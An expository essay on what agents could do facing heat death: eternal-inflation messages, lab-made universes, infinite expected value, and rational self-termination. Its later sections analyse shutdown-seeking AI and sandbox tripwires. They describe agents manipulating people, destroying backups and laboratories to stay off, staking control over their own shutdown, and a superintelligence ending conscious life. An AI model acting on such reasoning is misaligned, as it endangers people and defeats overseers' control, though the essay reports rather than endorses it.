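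In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues (2000) compare the inflaton, the field that drives inflation, to a ball rolling slowly down a nearly flat hill. Quantum fluctuations also make the field jump up or down at random, independently in separate regions. In most regions the field soon reaches the bottom and inflation stops, but in a few it jumps back up and inflation continues.

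Those few regions are enough to keep the process going. In the time it takes distances to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, volume grows 20-fold. If inflation stopped in half of space during that time, the other half would still end up ten times as large as the whole had been. Inflation therefore ends in any given place, but it always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions like ours.

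Measurements of the background radiation fit many predictions of inflation, but nobody has observed another region. Whether inflation is eternal also depends on the shape of the inflaton's hill, which is unknown. In his textbook *Particle Physics and Inflationary Cosmology*, Andrei Linde, who developed much of the theory, mentions a version of inflation without endless reproduction.

Linde (2014), in *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013*, concludes that life in our part of the universe may perish but will keep appearing elsewhere. An agent that wants only for life to exist somewhere would then not have to do anything. Ćirković and Bostrom (2000), in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, distinguish this kind of survival from the survival of a particular intelligence, which would have to leave its home region. Eternal inflation alone doesn't provide a way to leave.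 The boundary between our region and the space that is still inflating is our own Big Bang, which lies in the past, so no signal can cross it.

### Sending a message to a new region

Garriga and colleagues therefore looked for inflating regions that might form in our future. With a cosmological constant, the inflaton always has a tiny chance of tunnelling back up to a higher energy and starting a new bubble of inflation. A civilisation could seal a message in a very durable container, send it into space and hope that a bubble engulfs it.

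Black holes would also appear at random in such a universe. Garriga and colleagues calculate that black holes would outnumber the bubbles by a factor of about e^(10¹²²), so a container that survived long enough would almost certainly end up in one. It probably wouldn't survive that long, because their formula implies a wait of around e^(3 × 10¹²²) years, far longer than any lifetime in Dyson's timetable for matter.

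A civilisation could instead collapse a small region around the container. An outside observer would see only a black hole form, but a new inflating region might open up inside it. The chance per attempt is roughly e^(−1/H²), where H is the new region's expansion rate in Planck units. An H of 1 is about the fastest expansion that known physics can describe.

Faster expansion improves the odds but would tear apart any container wider than about 1/H. A container that small can hold at most 1/(12H²) units of information, because the information limit for black holes also applies to it.

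| Energy scale of the new inflation | H | Chance per attempt | Largest message, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroweak | 10⁻³⁴ | e^(−10⁶⁸) | about 10⁶⁸ |
| Grand unified | 10⁻⁷ | e^(−10¹⁴) | about 10¹³ |
| Highest that leaves room for a typical book | 10⁻⁴ | e^(−10⁸) | about 10⁷ |
| Planck | 1 | not small | less than 1 |

Together, the two formulas imply that each extra bit of the message divides the chance of success by about 4,000. If an attempt needed only one Planck mass, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, all the matter that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach would allow about 10⁶⁰ attempts. That would be enough to get a message of about 16 bits through, or three letters of the alphabet.

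The odds are this bad because the plan relies on quantum tunnelling. A civilisation could avoid tunnelling by creating a region with enough negative energy density. Known limits on negative energy would allow this only near the Planck scale, where the container can hold almost nothing. But physicists have established those limits only for fields that do not interact, and the gap between two closely spaced metal plates seems to violate them permanently.

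Another possibility is that spacetime curvature has an upper limit. The centre of every black hole might then open into a new inflating region, and an agent could drop its container into the black hole to reach it. Garriga and colleagues hope that gaps in current physics leave room for such routes. Their calculations all but rule out tunnelling, and the alternatives remain conjecture.

### Why a chain might outlast its members

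Garriga and colleagues accept Krauss and Starkman's argument that no single civilisation can last forever. But if each one passed its knowledge to a successor in a new region, the chain of civilisations might never end.

Suppose that each civilisation sends N messages, and each message has a chance p of reaching a successor that sends messages of its own. The average number of successors is pN. If this is 1 or less, the chain eventually dies out. If the successes are independent, the chain has about an 18 per cent chance of continuing forever when the average is 1.1, and about an 80 per cent chance when it is 2.

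The message could also be a device that rebuilds the original civilisation. For an artificial agent that consists of a program and its data, this would be much like moving to the new universe. But at the grand unified scale the agent would have to fit into about a terabyte, so it might have to send a simplified version of itself.

The agent would also lose control over what survived. Only finitely many different messages could fit in a container of limited size, and one of them will be best at getting its recipients to send it on. Garriga and colleagues expect that message to dominate, whatever its content. An agent whose goal made it slightly worse at copying itself would gradually disappear from the chain.

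The size limit also prevents knowledge from accumulating forever, so an endless chain would repeat itself, as Dyson's agent would with its finite memory. Tipler raised a similar objection to the standard inflationary models in *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation*.

Ćirković and Bostrom ask why, if travel between regions is possible, no older civilisation has reached ours. They suggest that new regions might form faster than travellers can settle them. Garriga and colleagues make the related argument that a region like ours contains infinitely many civilisations but receives only finitely many messages, so the chance of finding a message nearby is zero.

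### A universe from ten kilograms

The same physics led cosmologists to ask whether someone could create a universe in a laboratory. They would start with a false vacuum, a state in which a field such as the inflaton is stuck at a high energy density. Guth calculates in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* that inflation at the grand unified scale needs only about 10 kilograms of false vacuum. That much mass contains as much energy as humanity uses in half a day. But the creator would have to squeeze it into a region about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres across, at around 10⁵⁹ times the density of an atomic nucleus.

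A false vacuum has negative pressure, so its surroundings push inwards on it. It can still grow by creating new space, which is connected to ours by a narrow neck. From outside, it looks like a tiny black hole. The neck soon closes, leaving a separate universe.

The process is hard to start. Under the ordinary laws of gravity, a bubble above the critical mass of about 10 kilograms can grow without limit, but only if it began as a singularity, a point of infinite density like the one often assumed at the Big Bang. No such starting points seem to be available today. Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, proved that a spherical bubble must begin this way unless it contains matter that violates an energy condition that nearly all theories of matter obey at the classical level.

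Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory by quantum tunneling?*, looked for a way around the singularity. A creator could make a smaller bubble, which would normally expand a little and then collapse. Before collapsing, it might tunnel into a larger bubble of the same mass and keep growing. Guth considered the chance of this tunneling at the grand unified scale so small that it was effectively zero for a laboratory.

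Even that estimate rests partly on conjecture. The standard method requires a smooth geometry connecting the small bubble to the large one. Farhi, Guth and Guven found that none exists, so they extended the method and assumed that the answer still held. A second team reached the same result by a different method. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) notes that the result is still odd, because the original universe seems to play no part in creating the new one as the bubble's mass approaches zero.

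In *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, Linde (1992) doubted that anyone could make the starting bubble. The only known method is to heat a region until its fields change state, but the heat then contains far more energy than the false vacuum. In some of his models, inflation could begin with a few Planck masses, each with about as much energy as a car's tank of petrol. He roughly estimated that the chance of success would be worth considering only at temperatures near 10³² kelvin, and only if certain particles were extremely heavy or certain forces were strong.

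*From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) reviews later ideas for creating a universe. One is to hit a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, hard enough to make it inflate. Nobody has found a monopole, and accelerators might reach the required energy only if certain predictions of string theory are correct. An experimenter who succeeded might not know it, because the new universe would look much like an ordinary microscopic black hole.

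### What the creator would get

Linde found almost no practical use for such a universe. Nobody could draw energy from it, since that would violate the conservation of energy. Nobody could enter it either, because it would start out microscopically small and extremely dense, then disconnect from ours. Inflation would also stretch any message written on it so much that its inhabitants would live for billions of years in the corner of a single letter.

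He found one possible exception. If the creator could choose the state the new universe settled into, it could encode a message in the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. Garriga and colleagues question whether a creator would have any control over these values.

A new universe would therefore be useless to an agent that wants to finish its own calculations or protect its own planet, just like Olson's colonies that are too far away to report back. It could be valuable to an agent that wants more stars or more minds to exist, wherever they are, but that agent would never learn whether it had succeeded.

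### Moving before the region dies

Linde had earlier considered moving to another region instead of creating a universe. In *Life after inflation*, Linde (1988) calculated that our region will probably become an exponentially large black hole with inflating domains inside it. Ćirković reports that this would take about 10^(10,000) years, and that Linde suggested intelligent life could survive indefinitely by moving from one region to another.

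The prediction comes from a calculation within one family of inflationary models. The strategy is much more speculative, because it requires a route into a younger domain and an agent that can last until the route opens and then survive the trip. In the slowest scenario that Sandberg and colleagues considered, an agent's fuel runs out after about 10¹³⁰ years, so the agent would have to remain intact without fuel for almost the entire wait.

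### Intelligence as a way for universes to reproduce

Some writers believe that the purpose of intelligence is to create universes. They build on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that every black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes that make more black holes would then leave more descendants, as fitter organisms do.

In 1994, Louis Crane added intelligence to this picture by proposing, as Ćirković describes it, that advanced civilisations make black holes and so multiply universes. If a black hole's size doesn't matter, civilisations could create far more universes than stars do. The Sun's mass would be enough for 2 × 10¹⁸ black holes of a billion tonnes each, whereas the Milky Way's stars have produced perhaps 10⁸. If Smolin were right, selection could therefore favour universes whose constants allow intelligence to develop. James Gardner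 went further in *Biocosm* (2003), suggesting that the universe reproduces through intelligent life, which passes on laws friendly to life.

Clément Vidal proposes cosmological artificial selection, in which intelligent beings design new universes, perhaps after testing them in simulations. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (Vaas, 2009) divides this idea into three claims: that design explains why our universe's physical constants suit life, that life has a fundamental role in the cosmos, and that life could escape into a universe made for the purpose. The claims are independent, so even strong evidence that someone designed our universe would not show that anyone can leave it. Vaas points out that a designer would also need explaining, and considers a deeper physical theory or a multitude of universes more plausible.

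All these proposals, like Smart's analogy with embryos, assume without evidence that universes reproduce. Even if they do, an agent would make new ones only if doing so served a goal it already had.

### The entropy gap

In *Life Need Not Ever End*, Azarian suggests that an agent may not need to leave this universe. He relies on the cosmologist David Layzer's idea of an "entropy gap". As the universe expands, its maximum possible entropy may grow faster than its actual entropy, in which case the universe would never reach equilibrium. The biologist Stuart Kauffman concluded from this that there will always be more than enough free energy.

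This account is reasonable for a universe whose horizon keeps growing, but a cosmological constant fixes the size of the event horizon and therefore the maximum entropy of everything within an agent's reach. Ćirković notes that a 1982 calculation by Steven Frautschi, which found that entropy would approach its maximum without ever reaching it, doesn't apply to universes with event horizons. Even where entropy stays below its maximum, the free energy may be spread too thinly for an agent to collect.

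Azarian also cites Deutsch's suggestion that life might run on dark energy. According to a conference paper he quotes, simple machines could in theory extract power from a cosmological constant, but far too little to detect. Azarian gives no calculation showing that life could extract more, and his essay gives reason for hope mainly if dark energy fades.

### A tiny chance of unlimited value

An agent could try all these escapes with a small fraction of its resources and use the rest for its ordinary plans. But suppose it puts no limit on value and ranks plans by expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. A single new region of eternal inflation could contain infinitely many galaxies, so any chance of creating one, however small, would have infinite expected value and outweigh every plan with finite value. The agent would give up a guaranteed 10¹²⁰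 bits of computation for one more attempt at creating a universe.

An agent that maximises expected value could not choose sensibly between attempts to reach or create another universe, because a 99 per cent chance of infinite value and a chance of e^(−10¹⁴) both have infinite expected value. If eternal inflation is already producing infinitely many galaxies, adding more doesn't increase the total. Bostrom calls the resulting inability to prefer any action "infinitarian paralysis".

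The new universe might also contain infinite harm. Reducing Suffering's *lab universes creating infinite suffering* quotes Linde's remark that a milligram of matter might be enough to start infinitely many universes. An agent that cares about suffering would have to subtract infinite harm from infinite benefit, which has no definite answer.

One response is to cap the value an outcome can have. If an agent's ordinary plan already secures 99 per cent of the maximum, a chance p of a perfect outcome can add at most 0.01p of that maximum. At the odds in the table, that is practically nothing. The drawback is that a bounded goal makes an agent extremely cautious.

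Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. An agent that followed this rule would have to apply it to whole plans rather than to each attempt, because a million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since two plans with almost equal chances can fall on opposite sides of it.

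Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every response has such problems. Suppose an agent repeatedly accepts a 1 per cent cut in its chance of success in return for ten times the prize. Each trade looks excellent, but after a thousand of them the agent's chance has fallen from certainty to about one in 23,000. The agent must either accept this kind of gamble however small the chance becomes, refuse some trade that looks excellent, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

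An agent's plans probably depend more on whether the physics behind the tunnelling odds is right than on the odds themselves. If the agent gave a one-in-a-million chance to black holes leading to new regions, that would be vastly more than e^(−10⁸), and an agent with a bounded goal might still devote a few resources to investigating. In the example where it has already secured 99 per cent of the maximum, the expected gain would be at most 10⁻⁸ of the maximum, which would justify a research programme but not sacrificing a galaxy.

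## Self-termination as the best choice

Suppose an agent concludes that it can't escape to another universe and that heat death will eventually erase everything it does. It might then seem to have no reason to carry on. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Heat death will destroy everything the agent ever makes or achieves.
2. Nothing is worth doing unless some trace of it lasts forever.
3. So nothing the agent could do is worth doing.
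4. An agent with nothing worth doing should switch itself off.

The first step is probably right if there is a true cosmological constant. The fourth step does not follow from the third, because switching off leaves no permanent trace either, so stopping is as pointless as continuing by the standard in the second step. That standard is a claim about value, so physics can't establish it.

### Whether a distant end cancels present value

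In *The End of Time*, Woodward (2012) reports that some recent philosophers think cosmic time, which ends in heat death, has displaced the human scale on which people used to understand time. Thomas Nagel (1971) had already argued in *The Absurd* that a change of scale does not affect what matters. People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that, if so, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present actions will no longer matter then.

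Nagel also asked how it would help if our actions did still matter in a million years. If a proof has no value when an agent finds it, keeping the proof forever doesn't give it any. Likewise, if each thought were worthless in itself, the endless series of thoughts in Dyson's plan would be worthless too. An agent that accepted the futility argument because it considered each thought worthless would therefore gain nothing by escaping heat death.

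Nagel pointed out that many justifications end within a life. Taking aspirin for a headache is reasonable without any further purpose. But some activities are worthwhile only because of what comes later. An archive kept solely for future readers has no value if no one ever reads it. Heat death therefore gives an agent a reason to drop projects whose benefits would come only afterward, but no reason to drop others.

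Nagel thought life is absurd because we take our lives seriously even though we can step back and doubt everything we take seriously. LSE's *Week 20*, a course note on Nagel's essay, points out that Tolstoy, Camus and Nagel all reject suicide as a response to absurdity, for different reasons. Nagel argued that if nothing matters, then that doesn't matter either. An optimiser could have the same doubts about its final goal, but unless the doubts changed the goal, it would keep choosing whatever scored highest by that goal.

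### Testing the argument goal by goal

Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the value of what the agent does in each year, and suppose it has enough fuel for T years. If value adds up over time, stopping after s years gives a total of

V(s) = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_s

If every term is positive, the total keeps rising until the fuel runs out. Heat death limits the number of terms but doesn't make any of them negative, so the agent has no reason to stop early. If every term is negative, the best choice is to stop at once. If the signs are mixed, the agent has to look ahead. A year worth −3 followed by five years worth 1 each gives a total of 2, so the agent should continue through the bad year.

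Other goals do not add up value this way. An agent might care only about the state of the universe at the end of time, such as whether a monument is standing then. If every possible history ends in the same heat death, all its plans are equally good. The same is true if the agent cares about average value per year over all future time, because a finite total spread over infinitely many years averages zero. The futility argument comes closest to being right for these two goals, but even then the agent has no more reason to stop than to continue.

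The following comparison is for an agent with ten years of fuel left.

| What the agent values | Stop now | Run for ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, at +1 a year | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| Activity, at −1 a year | 0 | −10 | Stop |
| Only the final state of the universe | Same | Same | Tie |
| Average value per year over all time | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| A task it has already finished | 0 | 0, minus any cost or risk | Tie or stop |

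An agent that maximizes the average value of its active years may stop even though every remaining year would be good. If its first year is worth 0.9 and all later years are worth less, it does best to stop after that year, because continuing would lower the average.

An agent with a bounded goal might rest once it finishes its task, or it might keep checking its work, like Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) call this constant checking entrenchment in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. It arises when an agent maximises expected value, never assigns a possible event zero probability, and gets full value for reaching or exceeding a target. A goal with a deadline, such as making a thousand paperclips before the end of 2024, may avoid this, unless the agent doubts that its clock is right.

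### Why the zero point matters

In the table, stopping has a value of zero. The choice of zero point usually doesn't matter in decision theory, because subtracting the same amount from every outcome's value doesn't change how the outcomes rank. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found an important exception in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and no computer could run it exactly. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that could explain its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions with the highest expected reward.

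The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. This is because some programs never produce another output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death, which for such an agent means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a. If the only possible percepts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying at that step.

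Death could also be defined as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, receiving the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues proved that each plan has the same value under both definitions if the reward in the death state is zero. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the expected total reward, so the agent values death at zero even though its programmers never specified that value.

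They then considered an agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and at least one of its options has a nonzero value, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

In a simple example of the switch, an agent has fuel for four periods, and its rewards fall as the fuel runs low. It can stop at any time and doesn't discount later rewards.

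| Amount subtracted from every reward | Rewards in the four periods | Best plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Run for all four periods | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | Stop after two | 0.7 |
| 1 | −0.1, −0.4, −0.7, −0.9 | Stop at once | 0 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward turns an agent that runs for as long as it can into one that ends itself immediately. The subtraction applies once for every period the agent stays active, so it penalises long plans more than short ones. The reversal disappears if the designers include death as an explicit state and also subtract 1 for each period spent there. Stopping at once would then score −4 over the four periods, while running to the end would score −2.1.

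Whether such a machine prefers to exist can therefore depend on a number that its designers thought was arbitrary. The middle row also resembles a more realistic reason to stop before heat death. If staying active takes away a fixed amount of value each year and the agent achieves less each year, it should stop once the remaining years would take away more value than they add. This reason applies whether or not any trace of its work would last.

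AIXI also judges its own mortality poorly. It can observe only histories in which it survives, so each danger it lives through makes it more confident that its environment is safe. If every step carries a 10 per cent chance of death, surviving 22 steps makes AIXI's odds of a safe environment about ten times as high. An agent that has never stepped off a cliff gets no such evidence about cliffs and may still believe that doing so would kill it.

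Some agents avoid death without an explicit reward for surviving. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which game-playing agents learned from curiosity. They avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the beginning of the game, because the beginning had become too familiar.

### Would every rational agent stop?

In a 2013 book chapter, which Science 2.0 summarises, Sascha Vongehr made the much broader argument that sufficiently rational agents will use decision theory to conclude that they should end themselves, and that existence therefore depends on some irrationality. Vongehr extended this to whole societies and called the result "global suicide". On this view, a harmonious society would improve itself out of existence, which would explain why we see no aliens.

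The chapter includes a numerical example. An agent can pursue a plan with a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit of value and a 30 per cent chance of losing 3, for an expected value of −0.2. It can instead try to end itself, with a 90 per cent chance of success each time and a loss of 1 for each failure. Repeating this until it succeeds has an expected value of

−(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) = −0.11

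The agent's better choice is therefore to end itself. But if the first plan's chance of success rises from 70 to 73 per cent, its expected value becomes −0.08 and the agent should continue. The calculation shows that an agent should stop if every alternative is worse than nothing. It gives no reason to think that all rational agents are in that position, and neither does rationality alone, because the values come from the agent's goal.

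Self-destruction, like staying at home, would explain the absence of aliens only if it were almost universal. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even a rate of 99 per cent would do little to solve the puzzle. On Vongehr's own account, the remaining civilisations would be the less rational ones, and his argument gives no reason why they would not expand. The 2018 paper also finds that, once we account for how little we know, it would not be surprising if we were alone in the observable universe, so we would not need a theory in which every civilisation ends itself.

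### Machines that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose, as a safety measure, AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would block shutdown with barriers and remove them after the system had done useful work. For example, designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with cryptographic codes. A system that couldn't break the codes would do its tasks in exchange for access to the button. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, which would warn its designers that it had acquired a dangerous ability.

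Goldstein and Robinson argue that a system whose goal is to shut down is unlikely to entrench itself, because it can't do anything more once it has succeeded. A machine that has made a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can keep checking them. The shutdown-seeking system also can't wrongly believe that it has already shut down, since it has to exist to believe anything.

Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that a system designed this way might manipulate people into switching it off, because causing serious harm could be quicker than finishing a difficult task. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could switch off a misbehaving system and try again with better barriers. Designers could also shut the system down slowly, first reducing its computing power until it could do no more harm, so that misbehaviour would be less attractive than doing the task.

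Conitzer extends the design by placing the system inside two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any dangerous ability should let the system escape the inner sandbox and press the button before it can escape the outer one. Conitzer writes that for this to work, the designers must foresee every dangerous ability and test weaker systems before stronger ones, the system must press the button immediately, and people must stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down.

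These conditions are hard to meet for a superintelligent agent, especially one that wants to stay off permanently, because it can't be certain that nobody will restart it later. Suppose that pressing the button leaves a 1 per cent chance of a restart. The agent could reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent by first destroying every backup and every laboratory able to rebuild it, but people might catch it and keep it running.

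If the chance of getting caught is 2 per cent, the destructive plan succeeds 97.9 per cent of the time, and the agent should press its shutdown button instead. At 0.5 per cent, the plan succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time and becomes the better choice. Goldstein and Robinson rely on this kind of trade-off to argue that a system would not disempower humanity before shutting itself down. The trade-off offers less protection as the agent becomes more capable and so less likely to be caught.

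The danger grows if the agent has a broad idea of what counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent that identified with all its copies and similar versions might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they all stayed off. Conitzer adds that some versions of decision theory might lead an agent to help other AI systems shut down, because doing so would be evidence that similar systems would help it in return.

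Training could also produce the opposite failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that is supposed to seek shutdown but learns to value the steps towards it for their own sake. The agent might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

*The Shutdown Problem* proves that, under fairly mild conditions, more patient agents will give up more to cause or prevent their own shutdown. An agent patient enough to wait a trillion years for the universe to cool could therefore be willing to give up a great deal to control whether it is shut down.

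### Ending suffering before stopping

An agent whose own existence has negative value can solve that problem by terminating itself, but this wouldn't work for an agent that wants to minimise all suffering, because suffering elsewhere would continue. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), Eduard von Hartmann similarly argued that human extinction would be useless because nature would eventually produce another being like us and the misery would begin again. He thought only the end of the whole cosmos would be enough.

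Hartmann expected humanity to end the universe through a shared act of will, once most of the world's "spirit" was concentrated in humans and they could communicate well enough to decide together. If humans failed, beings on another planet might succeed long after the Earth had frozen. He offered no physical mechanism, and nothing in physics suggests that a collective decision could have this effect.

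In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that respects human values but discovers that conscious creatures suffer more than they realise, and decides that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth. Metzinger presents this as a thought experiment and does not estimate its probability. He accepts that its premise about suffering may be false, and that the superintelligence might instead help people change their brains so that their lives became worth living. Wild animals would still suffer, and even the superintelligence might be unable to help them.

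Metzinger also says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, since it would lack the bias towards survival that evolution gave us. But lacking that bias would not itself give the agent a reason to stop, and an agent that aims to minimise suffering might have strong reasons to stay active for a very long time.

If only one galaxy in a billion contained creatures that suffer, an agent with Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach about four such galaxies. Like any other expanding agent, it would have to leave early. After dealing with the suffering, it might have to guard against new life until the last stars burned out. Expanding would make sense only if the agent expected to prevent more suffering than its probes, conflicts and any conscious machines would cause. Sotala and Gloor, who study the risk of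 suffering on a vast scale, note that a superintelligence could enable or prevent it.

The Conversation's *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe* objects that Hartmann confused ending suffering with ending those who suffer. An agent could remove the causes of pain and let everyone live. This is a good objection for anyone who also values happy lives, but an agent that cares only about minimising suffering sees no difference between a painless world and an empty one. It would choose whichever was less likely to produce suffering again. To make it prefer the painless world, its designers would have to make it value happiness or survival too.

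### A maximiser's last productive act

Self-termination can also be the final step of a plan to produce as much as possible. Suppose an agent wants to make as many one-gram paperclips as it can, and has a 1,000-tonne factory and 10,000 tonnes of metal. While metal remains, the factory is more useful for making paperclips than as material for them. Once the agent has turned all the metal into 10 billion paperclips, it can make up to another billion from the factory itself.

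The agent would dismantle its least useful parts first, starting with spare machines and memory it no longer needed. It could dismantle its planning system once a simpler machine could finish the job. Some last tool would remain, since a machine can't turn all of itself into paperclips while still working. If that tool weighed a kilogram, the agent would make only 1,000 fewer paperclips.

An agent that wanted to compute would shrink in a similar way. Each kilogram of spare hardware fed to a black hole could provide enough energy for up to 10⁶⁸ bit erasures at the de Sitter temperature. The agent would need a working processor to use that energy, so it would keep at least one until near the end.

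Whether the agent dismantles itself depends on what it values. If it values the number of paperclips ever made, it can turn everything, including itself, into paperclips. If it values how long they last, it should keep a repair machine for as long as repairs preserve more value than turning the machine into paperclips would add. If rivals might melt the paperclips down, it may also need guards. In every case, it stops because its parts have become more useful as something else, rather than out of despair about heat death.

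### Doubt about physics as a reason to stay active

An agent that stays active can still shut itself down later, but it can't reverse a permanent shutdown. This matters most when it has no other reason to prefer one option over the other. An agent that cares only about the final state of the universe would be indifferent between shutting down and continuing if heat death were certain. If it gives even a small probability to a future it could influence, such as one in which dark energy fades, it has a reason to stay active and learn whether that future will occur.

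The agent could wait without using much fuel. If it extracted energy from matter spiralling into a black hole, one kilogram would power a one-watt observatory for about 160 million years. The agent could leave the rest of its fuel untouched while it measured the expansion of the universe.

Uncertainty about the future can also give an agent a reason to continue existing when its present existence has negative value. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of value by waiting for better evidence, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a good future. If that future is worth 500 units, the expected gain from waiting is only 0.5, so the agent should terminate itself now. It should wait if the future is worth 5,000 units, because the expected gain is then 5. If value has no upper limit, almost any chance of a good future could justify waiting, which brings back the problems with tiny chances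 of unlimited value.

The calculation assumes that the agent will still be able to stop if it learns that it faces the worse future. But a rival might capture it first and keep it running in a state it considers worse than non-existence. If waiting carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a capture worth −10,000, the expected loss would be 10 units, twice the gain from the better of the two futures. The agent would then have a reason to stop while it still could, however uncertain it was about the fate of the universe.
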